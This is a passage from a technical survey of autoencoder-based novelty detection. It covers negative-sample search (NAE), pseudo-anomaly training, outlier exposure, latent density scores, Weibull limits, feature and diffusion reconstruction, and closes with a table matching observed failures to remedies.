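| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 0.650 | 0.819 |

The improvement depended on starting the search from random codes. When the search started at training images instead, it stayed near them, so low-error regions far from the training data were never corrected. The MNIST average was then 0.679, hardly better than the plain autoencoder's.

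NAE scores a new image as quickly as an ordinary autoencoder, but training is slow, with one pass through MNIST taking ten minutes on a single V100 graphics card. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In shorter runs with 9 as the novel digit, AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.662 when Yoon and colleagues stopped scaling every code to unit norm. With codes of 16 to 128 numbers, NAE beat the best plain autoencoder of any code size, but with 2, 4 or 8 numbers it did worse than a plain autoencoder of the same code size. Yoon and colleagues chose settings using out-of-class images of a different kind from those in the tests. This helps less than seeing the test novelties would, but it is still more information than a strict one-class setup allows.

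Scaling every code to length 1 also removes the difference in norm that weak activation would produce, so detection depends on the reconstruction, as it does with OCGAN's tanh.

A small region of wrongly reconstructed images can remain because it adds little to Ω and the search may never reach it. Pixel values are bounded, so Ω is always finite, and the argument against endless lines does not guarantee that every distant image has a high error.

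### Training on artificial anomalies

A designer can also show the network what it should not reproduce. In 2021, Astrid and colleagues made pseudo-anomalies by altering normal video clips. If x is a normal clip and x̃ its altered version, the network learns to return the normal clip from either one:

‖G(E(x)) − x‖² for normal input, and ‖G(E(x̃)) − x‖² for altered input

At test time, the detector compares the reconstruction with the actual input, so an anomaly that the network removes leaves a large error.

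They used two kinds of alteration. One pastes a moving patch from an unrelated image onto the clip to imitate an unfamiliar object. The other skips up to four frames at a time, which makes people appear to move too fast. Each network saw altered clips about 20% of the time:

| Training | Ped2 | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clips only | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.713 |
| With patches | 0.948 | 0.849 | 0.725 |
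| With skipped frames | 0.965 | 0.847 | 0.760 |

Both networks also scored higher than MemAE, which has a very similar architecture. In one Avenue clip, a backpack was tossed into the air, and the network trained with patches reconstructed normal background in its place. The network trained with skipped frames reconstructed cyclists in the wrong place, as if they were moving at walking pace.

Each network had trouble with a kind of novelty it was not trained on. The network trained with patches did poorly on a skateboarder whose board was almost invisible, since only the movement was unusual. The network trained with skipped frames did poorly on a person pushing a stroller at normal speed. Neither detected a very thin bicycle well. The source of the patches mattered less, since patches from several different image collections improved detection on Ped2, as did patches cut from Ped2 itself.

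Achieving these AUROCs is also easier than detecting anomalies with a fixed alarm threshold would be. The researchers rescaled the scores within each test video so that the frame with the largest error scored 1 and the frame with the smallest scored 0. Every test video contained an anomaly, but in ordinary use a video without one would also have a frame that scored 1.

To avoid guessing what anomalies look like, Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, trained a second network to produce noise Δ for each normal input. Its loss is

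‖G(E(x + Δ)) − (x + Δ)‖² − λ‖Δ‖²

The first part rewards noise that the autoencoder reproduces, and the second rewards large noise. The autoencoder then learns to remove this noise, and the two networks keep training in turn. Like NAE, the method searches for inputs that the current autoencoder reconstructs but should not, but it starts from in-class data and needs no long sampling chain. Scoring takes no extra computation because the detector uses only the autoencoder.

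The setting λ determines whether the noise exposes this weakness. Suppose the autoencoder reproduces the normal input perfectly and a share r of the noise Δ. The loss is then ((1 − r)² − λ)‖Δ‖². With λ = 0.1, the default for video, larger noise lowers the loss only if the autoencoder reproduces more than about 68% of it. With λ = 10, the default for images, larger noise lowers the loss even if the autoencoder removes all of it. The image version may therefore act more like ordinary training on strong noise.

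Astrid and colleagues report improvements on video, CIFAR-10 and network traffic, which suggests that the method transfers better between types of data than skipped frames do. But their default video results are the best of five runs, which overstates what a single run would usually achieve.

### Training on real outliers

Auxiliary outliers are real examples from outside the known class, such as photographs of other objects. They have no normal version for the network to return, so training has to raise their error directly:

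L = l(x) + μ · max(0, m − l(x′))

where x is in-class, x′ is an outlier, μ sets the weight of the outlier term, and m is the error at which the term stops acting. Without this limit, the network could lower its loss forever by making its output for outliers ever more extreme.

A small linear example shows why the benefit may not carry over. In-class inputs have the form (t, 0, 0), and the network multiplies the three coordinates by 1, a and b. Training on in-class data does not constrain a or b. Suppose both start at 0.9, and all the training outliers differ from the class in the second coordinate. Training can satisfy the outlier term by reducing a to 0 while leaving b at 0.9. The novelty (0, 5, 0) then has a squared error of 25, but (0, 0, 5) has a squared error of 0.25. A threshold of 1 would catch the first and miss the second, although they are equally far from the class.

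In 2024, Astrid and colleagues warned that detectors trained on real anomalies tend to overfit because the examples are not varied enough. Generated outliers can fail in the same way, as RODEO did on the fine defects in MVTec-AD. Outliers help most when they differ from the normal class in the same ways as future novelties, but a designer often cannot know what those differences will be.

A fair test includes whole kinds of novelty that were left out of training. A detector trained with patches should be tested on unusual movement, and one trained on photographs of other objects should be tested on scratches, blur and missing parts. Results for familiar and unfamiliar kinds should be reported separately, because an average can hide a gain on one and a loss on the other.

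### Combining reconstruction error with latent density

If the decoder reproduces a novelty but its code is unusual, the designer can leave the network alone and change the score. Denouden and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to reconstruction error, which works best if the in-class codes form a single cloud. DAGMM, the deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model, instead fits several clouds. It joins the code and measures of reconstruction error into one vector u, and scores the input by

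s(x) = −log Σₖ πₖ N(u; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each cloud k has a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ. A second network estimates how strongly each input belongs to each cloud, and both networks train together.

Suppose the codes of left-facing trucks cluster around −2 and those of right-facing trucks around 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. A novelty with the code 0 lies at the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. But it is 6.7 standard deviations from the centre of each cluster, so its density under the mixture is very low.

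Published results do not show a clear benefit from DAGMM's combined score. On KDDCUP, a collection of network connections, Gong and colleagues (2019) report F-measures of 0.937 for DAGMM, 0.934 for a plain autoencoder and 0.964 for MemAE. On the MNIST test with one digit left out, Yoon and colleagues found that DAGMM's AUROC averaged 0.423, which is below chance and below the plain autoencoder's score. A combined score depends on a good density estimate, and training the encoder to fit its codes to the mixture can change which differences the codes preserve.

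### Weibull limits and the space they bound

A rule that rejects unusual codes can also limit open space risk. Mundt and colleagues fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances d between in-class codes and their mean. For a new code, the fitted probability of a smaller distance is

ω(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − a)/b)^κ)

where a is the distance at which the distribution starts, b sets its scale and κ its shape. The detector rejects the input if ω(d) exceeds a limit. For example, with a = 2, b = 1 and κ = 2, a limit of 0.95 rejects every distance above 3.73.

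With a single known class, the Weibull fit amounts to a threshold on distance. The curve never reverses the order of two distances, so it cannot improve AUROC. A limit set to pass 95% of held-out in-class data accepts essentially the same codes as a cutoff at the 95th percentile of the raw distances. The fit is more useful with several known classes, because it puts distances from clouds of different widths on the same scale.

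Whether the accepted region is bounded depends on the distance used. With Euclidean distance, the limit encloses a ball in latent space. Mundt and colleagues used cosine distance, which ignores the length of the code, so the limit encloses an unbounded cone. The cone's open space risk approaches 1 as the ball used to measure it grows, as it does for a half-space. The cone also accepts a code with very weak activation if its direction is typical.

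Even a useful limit accepts out-of-class inputs whose codes fall in the in-class region. In the 2019 experiments, Mundt and colleagues also tested an ordinary classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST. With the limit set to accept 95% of clothing images, it rejected only 39% of CIFAR-10 images and 31% of house-number images, so most of the unfamiliar images had features inside the accepted region.

For the variational classifier without a decoder, averaging over 50 copies of the network with randomly disabled units raised rejection from 47% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 32% to 59% on house numbers. This requires many more network passes per image, and the classifier still accepted 41% of the house numbers.

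### Bounding the accepted inputs

Limiting both the codes and the reconstruction error bounds the set of accepted inputs. If a code lies in a closed, bounded region M and the squared error is below τ, the input lies within √τ of an image decoded from M. A continuous decoder maps M to a bounded set of images, so the accepted inputs are bounded too. The error limit is needed because an encoder can give distant inputs the same code, and the code limit is needed because the decoder may extrapolate.

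The earlier example in a plane makes this concrete. The known class consists of the points (t, t) with t between −1 and 1, the code is the average of the two coordinates, and the decoder repeats it. With τ = 0.25, the rules accept the following:

| Rule | (1000, −1000) | (1000, 1000) | (0.9, 0.5) | Accepted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in M | accepted | rejected | accepted | infinite |
| Error below τ | rejected | accepted | accepted | infinite |
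| Both | rejected | rejected | accepted | 2.8 |
| Error below τ, code cut off at −1 and 1 | rejected | rejected | accepted | 3.6 |

The last rule works without a latent score. If a layer's output levels off, as with a sigmoid or tanh, any continuous layers after it have bounded output. The reconstruction then stays within a bounded set, so the reconstruction error grows as the input moves far away from that set.

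The decoupling autoencoder uses this property when some out-of-class examples are available. It lowers the error on in-class data and raises it on the out-of-class examples while learning the threshold. One part of its loss shrinks the threshold, and a classification loss keeps the threshold from rejecting the known class. The layers that level off bound the accepted inputs, and the out-of-class examples help determine how tightly the threshold fits.

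A bound is most useful for sensor readings and other data that can take very large values. Pixel values already have limits, so every image detector accepts a bounded set of images, but that set may still contain nearly every photograph. No rule in the table detects (0.9, 0.5), which has an in-class code and a small error. Detecting it requires a different metric, more precise reconstruction of the known class or a code that preserves the difference.

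### Reconstructing pretrained features

Many recent industrial detectors reconstruct features instead of pixels. A frozen backbone φ first converts the image into features. A smaller network R learns to reconstruct the features of normal images, and the score for each patch is

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − R(φ(x))‖²

Reconstructing features from an extractor φ instead of pixels addresses the weakness of pixel error, which penalises harmless shifts in position and can overlook a small but important defect. But if φ gives a defective part and a normal part the same features, the reconstruction model R receives the same input for both, so no change to R can separate them.

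A network can still copy defects into its output, as You et al. found in 2022 when they trained one network on all 15 categories of MVTec-AD. Dinomaly, a later detector built on a frozen DINOv2 backbone, makes copying harder. It randomly drops values in the bottleneck during training, uses a form of attention that cannot easily focus on a single patch, and compares groups of layers rather than requiring an exact match at every layer. Even with these changes, training on normal images alone does not guarantee that the network will replace a defect with normal content.

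High scores with pretrained features may come from the features themselves rather than from reconstruction. For instance, Khan and Krawczyk's 2025 detector reached an AUROC of 0.975 on MVTec-AD without a decoder, using only distances between DINOv2 features. To find out how much R contributes, a designer should compare it with nearest-neighbour distances on the same features.

### Diffusion-based reconstruction

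Diffusion detectors, which replace unusual details by adding noise and then removing it, have no short code that must land in M. The noisy image is

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The noise level determines how much evidence of the novelty remains. Suppose a scratch changes 20 pixel values by 0.3, so the total difference from the normal version has length 0.3 × √20 = 1.34. At a = 0.5, even an ideal test that knew both versions would choose the wrong one 25% of the time. At a = 0.1 it would be wrong 41% of the time, so little evidence of the scratch remains.

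A large unfamiliar object that changes 1,000 values by the same amount is much harder to erase. Even at a = 0.1, the ideal test would be wrong only 6% of the time. The network can still reproduce the object's outline or colours if it has learned to use them. More noise would remove these features, but it would also remove details of in-class images and raise their errors. A designer therefore has to balance missed novelties against false alarms, and different novelties need different noise levels. Scoring is also slower than with an autoencoder, because removing the noise usually takes many network passes.

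Newer designs have not eliminated the original problem. *SurvAD* in 2026 still measures the survival of anomalies in diffusion reconstructions. An AUROC near 1 on MVTec-AD shows that a detector ranks that dataset's defects correctly, but not how it handles other kinds of novelty.

### Choosing a remedy

A designer can usually identify the failure by inspecting the code, the reconstruction and the errors of both groups. The table matches common observations to the changes most likely to help:

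| Observed failure | Remedy to try | What may still be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codes in M decode to out-of-class images | OCGAN's search for bad codes, or NAE | Small regions that the search does not reach |
| The decoder reproduces inputs far from the training data | Memory, a layer that levels off, or a limit on latent distance | Novelties close to the known class |
| The network reproduces blends of known kinds | Sparse memory, NAE or a mixture density on the codes | Blends that resemble a stored prototype |
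| The novelty has a low error but an unusual code | Reconstruction error combined with latent distance or density | Novelties with in-class codes |
| The novelty has an in-class code and is visibly replaced, but its pixel error is small | Comparison of features instead of pixels | Differences that the features ignore |
| The network copies nearly every input | A shorter code, pseudo-anomalies or noise in the bottleneck | Novelties that vary in the same ways as the known class |
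| The detector misses a kind of novelty that the designer can describe | Artificial or real examples of that kind in training | Other kinds of novelty |
| Known inputs have large errors | A larger memory, a longer code or less noise | Novelties that the less restricted network can now reproduce |
| Small perturbations reverse the ranking | Robust training, tested with attacks on the actual score | Stronger attacks and unaltered novelties with low errors |
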